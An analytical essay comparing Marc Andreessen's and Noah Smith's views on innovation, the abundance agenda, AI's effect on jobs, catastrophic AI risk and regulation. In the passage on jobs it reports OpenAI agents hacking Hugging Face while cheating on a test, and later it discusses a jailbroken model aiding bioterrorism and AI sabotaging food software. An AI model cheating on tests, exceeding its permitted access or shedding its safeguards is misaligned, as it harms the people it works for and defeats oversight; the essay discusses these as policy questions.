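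Andreessen's objection to government has limits too. He writes that markets create the wealth to pay for "basic research, social welfare programs, and national defense", and he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He does oppose a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Both he and Smith would let the government fund research, but Andreessen presents it as something a rich country can afford, while Smith thinks it helped make the country rich.

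Hayek's argument doesn't settle this in Andreessen's favour, because prices carry information only about things that somebody is ready to buy. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone with federal support. Two decades later an enzyme from one of those bacteria made it practical to copy DNA quickly in a laboratory. An entrepreneur in 1966 could not have learned from prices to look there, and no planner knew to look there either. But a government can fund many scientists to follow their own ideas without knowing where the useful discoveries will be. That kind of funding fits Hayek's point about scattered knowledge better than a single national plan would.

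On bureaucracy, Smith's example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. Private citizens can sue over whether a study was thorough enough, and Smith complains that they can delay a project for years even if it already complies with every environmental law. Andreessen would presumably agree, but Smith's remedy is a competent agency that checks projects against the law and quickly approves those that pass, which requires more capable officials. In May 2025 the Supreme Court moved partway towards this by telling judges to defer to agencies about the scope of NEPA studies, though the ruling did nothing to speed up the agencies themselves.

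Smith's argument about monopolies is weaker. He points out that the transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and that much of the basic research behind generative AI came from Google. Both companies were profitable enough to pay for research that would mostly benefit others. This is a good answer to Andreessen's claim that monopolies don't care because they don't have to. But a monopoly that is good at making discoveries may still be bad at letting other people use them. The transistor spread partly because of a 1956 antitrust settlement that made Bell license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and three co-authors found in 2020 that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation by companies in other industries, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out rivals.

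The dispute over sustainability is partly about what the word means. Smith suspects that Andreessen is objecting to people who use it as a cover for degrowth. He imagines a small band living off a grove of fruit trees. They can't digest the seeds, so the seeds grow into new trees. Then somebody works out how to cook the seeds. Everyone eats better and GDP goes up, until the old trees die with nothing to replace them. The people could stop cooking seeds, which is the degrowth solution, but Smith would rather they learned to plant some and eat the rest. He thinks solar power can play the same role as planting for a civilisation that grew up on fossil fuels, and he names short-termism as the real enemy.

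Andreessen also believes that technology repairs environmental damage, and he notes that US carbon emissions per person are lower than a century ago. But the climate responds to total emissions, and America's have more than doubled because its population has roughly tripled. Smith's story also has a gap. Knowing how to plant trees is not enough if the families share the grove, because each one gains by cooking its own seeds and leaving the planting to its neighbours. They also need a rule about who plants, which gives the state a role.

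### The 2% that inventors keep

Smith and Andreessen draw opposite conclusions from the small share of an innovation's value that goes to its inventor. Andreessen cites Nordhaus's estimate that this share is 2%. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, he calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Suppose an invention would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $100 million to society. A maker who captures 2% of that value would earn $2 million and lose $8 million overall, so a profit-seeking company would not build it and society would go without it. The same is true of every invention worth less than 50 times what it costs. But if the government contributes $8 million, the maker breaks even and the rest of society gets $98 million of benefits for its money. Smith sees this as the externality problem and treats the statistic as a case for public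 funding. He remarks that philanthropy is "wildly insufficient" for most social problems and that innovation is no exception.

Andreessen's conclusion is still right about inventions that exist, and Nordhaus's figure is a good reply to the complaint that the makers of a new technology have taken most of the gains. But the figure doesn't measure whether people are inventing enough, and the smaller the share inventors keep, the more inventions probably never get made.

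The example exaggerates the size of the problem. Nordhaus estimated an average for the whole economy and measured only profits above the normal return on investment, so inventors may recover more than $2 million of a $10 million cost. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen also found that society's return on research exceeds the firm's, though by far less than 50 to 1. Two of Andreessen's patron saints also see a role for government. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for a theory of growth in which markets left to themselves produce too little research, and Nordhaus is best known for recommending a tax on carbon.

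### The abundance agenda

The abundance agenda is the movement that best fits Smith's view of government. It aims to make housing, energy and other goods plentiful by removing barriers to building and making government more capable. Its main text is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. In his review, Smith wrote that he had waited a long time for the book, and disclosed that Thompson had given him his first paid opinion-writing job.

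Klein and Thompson want Americans to have more housing, green energy, transport, innovation and health care. They blame much of the shortage on progressives, who back these goals and then obstruct them. Smith picks out three kinds of policy from their account: environmental laws that let almost anyone sue over a project, contracting rules that add requirements to public works, and the outsourcing of government work to nonprofits and consultants who have little reason to save money. California has spent billions of dollars on a high-speed railway that carries no passengers, and Smith writes that Joe Biden's programmes for car chargers and rural broadband produced almost none of either. Texas, with looser rules and conservative politicians, has built more housing and green energy than California.

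Smith observes that all three policies hamper the government more than they hamper private companies. Americans who favour big government have built one that is good at handing out money and bad at doing anything else. It lacks state capacity, the ability to carry out its decisions quickly and competently. In *Progressives take their best shot at Abundance (but it falls short)*, Smith (2025) complained that critics who call the book libertarian had missed this argument. In *The Trouble with Abundance*, the economist Frankel (2025) thinks "competent capacity" would be a clearer name for what Klein and Thompson want.

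The confusion is understandable, because people with very different views of government like Klein and Thompson's book. In *A Scarcity of Abundance*, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan welcomed it and pointed to its long discussion of housing, where the solution is deregulation. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, a critic from the left, could not tell whether Klein and Thompson wanted sweeping deregulation or something like Franklin Roosevelt's public works. Smith replies that she is asking the wrong question, and that government should use deregulation or public housing according to which gets homes built. He compares this to Deng Xiaoping's remark that the colour of a cat doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. Andreessen would also welcome more housing, but a good public housing programme would be awkward for him because he lists statism among his enemies.

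Smith's main criticism is that Klein and Thompson are too polite. They keep saying that the goals behind the obstruction are worthy, while he thinks some of the obstruction is corrupt or stupid and that some progressives can't bear for tech founders to get rich. He is content for the rich to get richer if ordinary people live better, with redistribution to reduce the inequality. Teachout's argument, however, is about power and doesn't depend on envy. She wants to break up Google and Meta because she believes this would allow more innovation, and the Bell settlement is some evidence for that.

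Resentment of the rich also can't explain all the opposition to building. In his 2020 essay *It's Time to Build*, Andreessen complained that American cities had too little housing. Two years later The Atlantic reported that he and his wife had written to the town of Atherton, California, one of the richest in the country, to object to plans that would have allowed apartment buildings there.

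## Where they differ on AI: jobs, catastrophic risk and regulation

Andreessen and Smith both think people can keep working however good AI becomes, and both rely on the theory of comparative advantage. It holds that a producer who is better at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to others, because its time is limited. Andreessen writes that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Smith made a weaker claim in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024, reissued in 2026). He thinks people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better than them at every task, provided something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

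### Doctors, engineers and horses

The limit Smith has in mind is computing power, or compute. In his example, one unit of compute can run an AI doctor for an hour's appointment worth $1,000, or an AI engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Suppose she would make a poor engineer and produce only $50 in the same hour. There are then two ways to divide the work:

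| | AI produces | Human produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the engineering, human sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| AI sees the patient, human does the engineering | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |

A human doctor still sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it, because using compute for the appointment would leave less for engineering.

Now suppose chipmakers build so much compute that its best uses run out and a unit rents for $100, so an AI appointment costs $100. The human doctor does a fifth as much good in the same hour, so she can charge only about $20. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but she can't live on what it pays. The theory implies that some work is worth paying her to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover her rent. Andreessen adds that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, which is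 true of machines that help a worker but not necessarily of machines that do the whole job.

Smith answers the objection about cheap compute by arguing that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. That may happen, but the price of computing has fallen for decades even as total spending on it has grown, and the human doctor's wage depends on the price rather than on total spending. Smith himself points readers to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages fall abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

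His argument fails more completely if AI competes with people for something both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once cars arrived, the land and labour used for stables were worth more elsewhere. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. People don't need compute, but they need energy and land, and the owners of AI might outbid them for both. Smith thinks other bottlenecks will probably limit compute first, since the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

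Smith wrote in 2026 that his essay amounts to a case for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. This differs greatly from Andreessen's position, because Andreessen's guarantee requires a free market and the high wages Smith describes may depend on the government restricting it.

Smith's most recent reason for optimism about jobs is the unreliability of AI agents rather than scarce compute. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company had told to pursue a goal relentlessly, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. In *Roundup #87*, Smith (2026) argued that AI can replace workers only by running unsupervised for long periods, that swarms of agents which do so are "inherently unstable", and that companies will therefore need people to keep AI on task. This protection could be temporary,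 because engineers are trying to make agents more reliable. It could also cover few jobs, because one person may be able to supervise a great many agents.

Smith has been right so far to distrust forecasts of mass unemployment. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy* (2025), he judged that every alarm up to then had been false, but allowed that AI might start destroying jobs later. He is also modest about his own forecasts, observing in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* that even plausible predictions about work "tend to get falsified almost as quickly as they're made".

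### From chatbot to genie

Smith's view of catastrophic risk has changed much more. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he argued that language models could only talk, so they could kill everyone only by persuading people to destroy themselves or by teaching someone how to do it, for instance with a biological weapon. In December 2025, Smith (2025) argued in *My thoughts on AI safety* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably coexist peacefully with humanity.

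Smith revised the first of these views in February 2026, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He had become more worried about catastrophe. He had missed that code is a language too, and that a model able to write and run it could carry out a plan instead of just describing one.

Of the three dangers Smith considered, a robot takeover seemed distant to him, because an AI that wanted to do without people would have to control mines, chip factories and robot production, and robotics is still rudimentary. He also expects an AI that advanced to see that cooperation works better than genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This analogy is weak, because people became more peaceful towards each other, but Smith admits that human progress has been destructive for most animals.

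Smith was somewhat more worried about food. Software runs nearly all the farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries, and he expects AI to write that software before long. If it failed, or if an AI sabotaged it, there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. Smith cites a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which programmers who used AI while learning a new coding tool scored 17% lower on a quiz about the tool than those who coded by hand. He ranked this danger below the worst because many companies make AI, so people could probably use one system to repair what another had broken.

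Smith ranked engineered pathogens as the top AI risk. People are very vulnerable to new viruses, laboratories are becoming more automated, and he feared that someone without the expertise could use AI to have a pathogen designed and made.

Liron Shapira, an AI safety campaigner who puts the chance of doom at about 50%, interviewed Smith about the change soon afterwards in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Smith had told him in December that the chance of human extinction was 0.1%, and thought he would have put the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%. He now said about 10% for the two together. He explained that AI was turning from a chatbot into a "genie" before it became a "god". He thinks a god would have its own purposes and little reason to kill anyone, whereas a genie obeys people, some of whom want to kill. He is therefore reassured when AI disobeys, because it might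 refuse to help a murderer, or cause a small disaster that frightens governments into acting before a large one.

The 10% figure deserves little weight. Smith said he had questioned several AI models, whose estimates began at about 1.5%, and "badgered" them until they gave 10%. He also noted that forecasters' estimates in a 2023 study clustered around zero and 10%, and thought it safer to act as if the higher group were right.

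His reasons for hope about jobs also fit awkwardly with his reasons for fear. He thinks agents are too unstable to replace an office worker but obedient enough to carry out a mass murder. He told Shapira that driving a car down the street takes much more reliability than destroying the world. That may resolve the tension, because a killer can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. Whether it does depends on how many difficult steps lie between a design and a working pathogen, which is a question for biologists.

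### Economists, biologists and a 10% risk

By August, Smith had devoted a whole essay to the danger, *Here's how we're all going to die* (Smith, 2026). In it he imagines an angry teenager who uses a jailbroken AI model, one with its safeguards removed, to order engineered viruses from a careless laboratory. He gave AI-enabled bioterrorism, "off the top of my head", a 10% chance of ending civilisation and a 30% chance of doing world-changing damage. He answered the objection that AI will also design vaccines by saying that their makers would start only after people had begun to die. Doctors took months to distribute the Covid vaccines even after they knew how to make them.

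Several biologists think Smith is wrong. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Claus Wilke, who points out that he, unlike Smith, has designed viruses on a computer. Sam Rodriques, who builds AI for scientific research, says people have badly misjudged the risk and that the benefits to medicine will be much larger.

The evidence on what AI adds is mixed. On a 2025 test of laboratory troubleshooting, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In February 2026, the research group Active Site reported that in a randomised trial of 153 novices, access to AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, did not significantly raise the share who completed a set of core laboratory tasks.

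That is roughly Smith's answer to the biologists. In December, Smith and Ramez Naam, a technology writer and frequent guest on the newsletter, called AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity (*AI biosecurity*, 2026). Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI. In October the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050, and it did so within weeks. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting, their median answer was 2030, but it had already done so by April 2025.

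These examples show that expert reassurance is unreliable, but they don't show that the catastrophe is likely. A computer can check a proof, but a biologist has to test a virus in living cells, and faster thinking does not make the cells grow faster. Smith accepts that biology differs from mathematics. His better argument is that a national defence takes years to build, so governments should prepare for the AI that will exist when the defence is ready. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, adds that a cautious scientist who saw how to make such a weapon would keep quiet, so the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring.

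### Andreessen and a16z on regulation

In his manifesto, Andreessen lists "existential risk" as one of the names for what he sees as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. He counts car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that most deliberate misuses of AI are already crimes, and that governments should use AI for defence, including biological defence. He also wanted open-source AI to spread freely.

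Andreessen's firm, a16z, has since put a lot of money behind this position. In 2025 it supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. That August, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress and had sponsored a bill requiring AI companies to have safety plans. In December, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The fund spent money in congressional primaries in 2026, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

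The firm accepts some rules. The federal law it proposed in December 2025 would punish harmful uses of AI and require some transparency from developers, but it would stop states from regulating how companies build models. Regulating use makes sense for fraud or discrimination, because a court can fine the company afterwards and the fine deters others. It works much less well for Smith's teenager, because someone who wants to die along with everyone else does not fear prison, and no fine could compensate the victims.

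Andreessen compares resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of vehicles. John Q replies that Parliament wrote those laws for steam traction engines, which frightened horses, and dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car. The comparison is partly right, since the rest of the law lasted until 1896 and would have been a nuisance to early motorists. But England had at most a few dozen cars by then, and nearly all deaths from cars came later.

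### What Smith wants done

Smith told Shapira that a 10% risk justifies "drastic action", but that whether a pause in AI development is the right policy "is actually beyond me". He mainly wanted people to be more frightened. He thinks policymakers never act decisively against something that has never happened. He therefore thinks campaigners should warn them about bioterrorism, which resembles things they have seen, before raising superintelligence.

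In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies "pace the frontier", or agree to slow their progress so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) responded that sceptics and China also had to become "properly scared".

By 20 November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) was "increasingly skeptical" that people were having the right argument. They were arguing for or against a slowdown according to whether they expected AI to start improving itself, each version building a smarter one until it became godlike. Naam thinks this is not close, because AI can still automate only short pieces of research and each advance takes more resources than the last. But the evaluator METR guesses that AI is responsible for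 most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Smith's own August scenario helps explain why self-improvement might not be the right thing to argue about, since the teenager in it gets what he needs from a Chinese model that is some way behind the best, even if nobody ever builds a godlike AI.

In December, Smith called for better physical defences against such a pathogen and for society to work as hard as it can to stop anyone from creating one. The defences he discusses are vaccines and treatments, early detection of new diseases, and equipment that sterilises indoor air. He thinks these won't be enough by themselves, because doctors cannot repair a human body until it is nearly impregnable, as programmers can with software. For prevention, AI models he consulted recommended keeping people involved in biological research, but he doubts that laboratories around the world will do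 so when full automation is faster.

Smith predicts that public anger at the AI industry, rather than biological risk, will lead the US government to partly nationalise the big AI companies. Nationalisation could let officials decide which American models to release, but it would not give them control over Chinese models that anyone can download. It is therefore a poor answer to biological risk, the danger Smith fears most.

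### Faith in society and the cost of delay

In 2023 Smith argued that scientists who refuse to build something lack faith in society, which he trusted to choose well in the long run. Engineered pathogens are a serious problem for this argument. Suppose a million people can use a dangerous tool, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to commit mass murder with it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is

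1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Nearly everyone in this society has chosen well, but that doesn't change the outcome. Smith's account of factory laws and safer cars also assumed that people would survive the early accidents and learn from them.

Society still has a choice, but it has to make it earlier, when it decides who can get the tool. Smith accepts this when he calls for preventing these weapons from being created. His call also makes a scientist who withholds knowledge look more reasonable than he did in 2023. Smith now recommends Esvelt, who defends keeping quiet about dangerous knowledge. One scientist's refusal won't achieve much if others publish the same result, so Smith could say that restraint has to be collective too.

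Accelerationists rightly answer that delay also kills people. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, so that each year of delay means 20 million more deaths, and that the collapse of civilisation would kill 7 billion. A year's delay then saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of collapse by at least about 0.3 percentage points. Reducing a 10% risk to 9.7% would be enough, but if the risk is only 0.1%, even removing it completely would not justify the delay. Andreessen's slogan leaves out the risk of collapse, and Smith's estimate of it is a guess.

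A delay is also only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the teenager gets his model at about the same time. A slowdown would help if China joined it or if somebody used the extra time to build defences, and those defences require new technology. The accelerationists have a good case on this point, and Smith and Vitalik Buterin, the proponent of "defensive acceleration", largely agree with them.

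Markets may still provide too little of this protection. Clean air in a school also protects everyone the pupils meet outside it, but the school pays the whole bill. Schools and landlords will therefore buy less than society needs unless a government helps to pay. Smith made the same argument about research funding in 2023.
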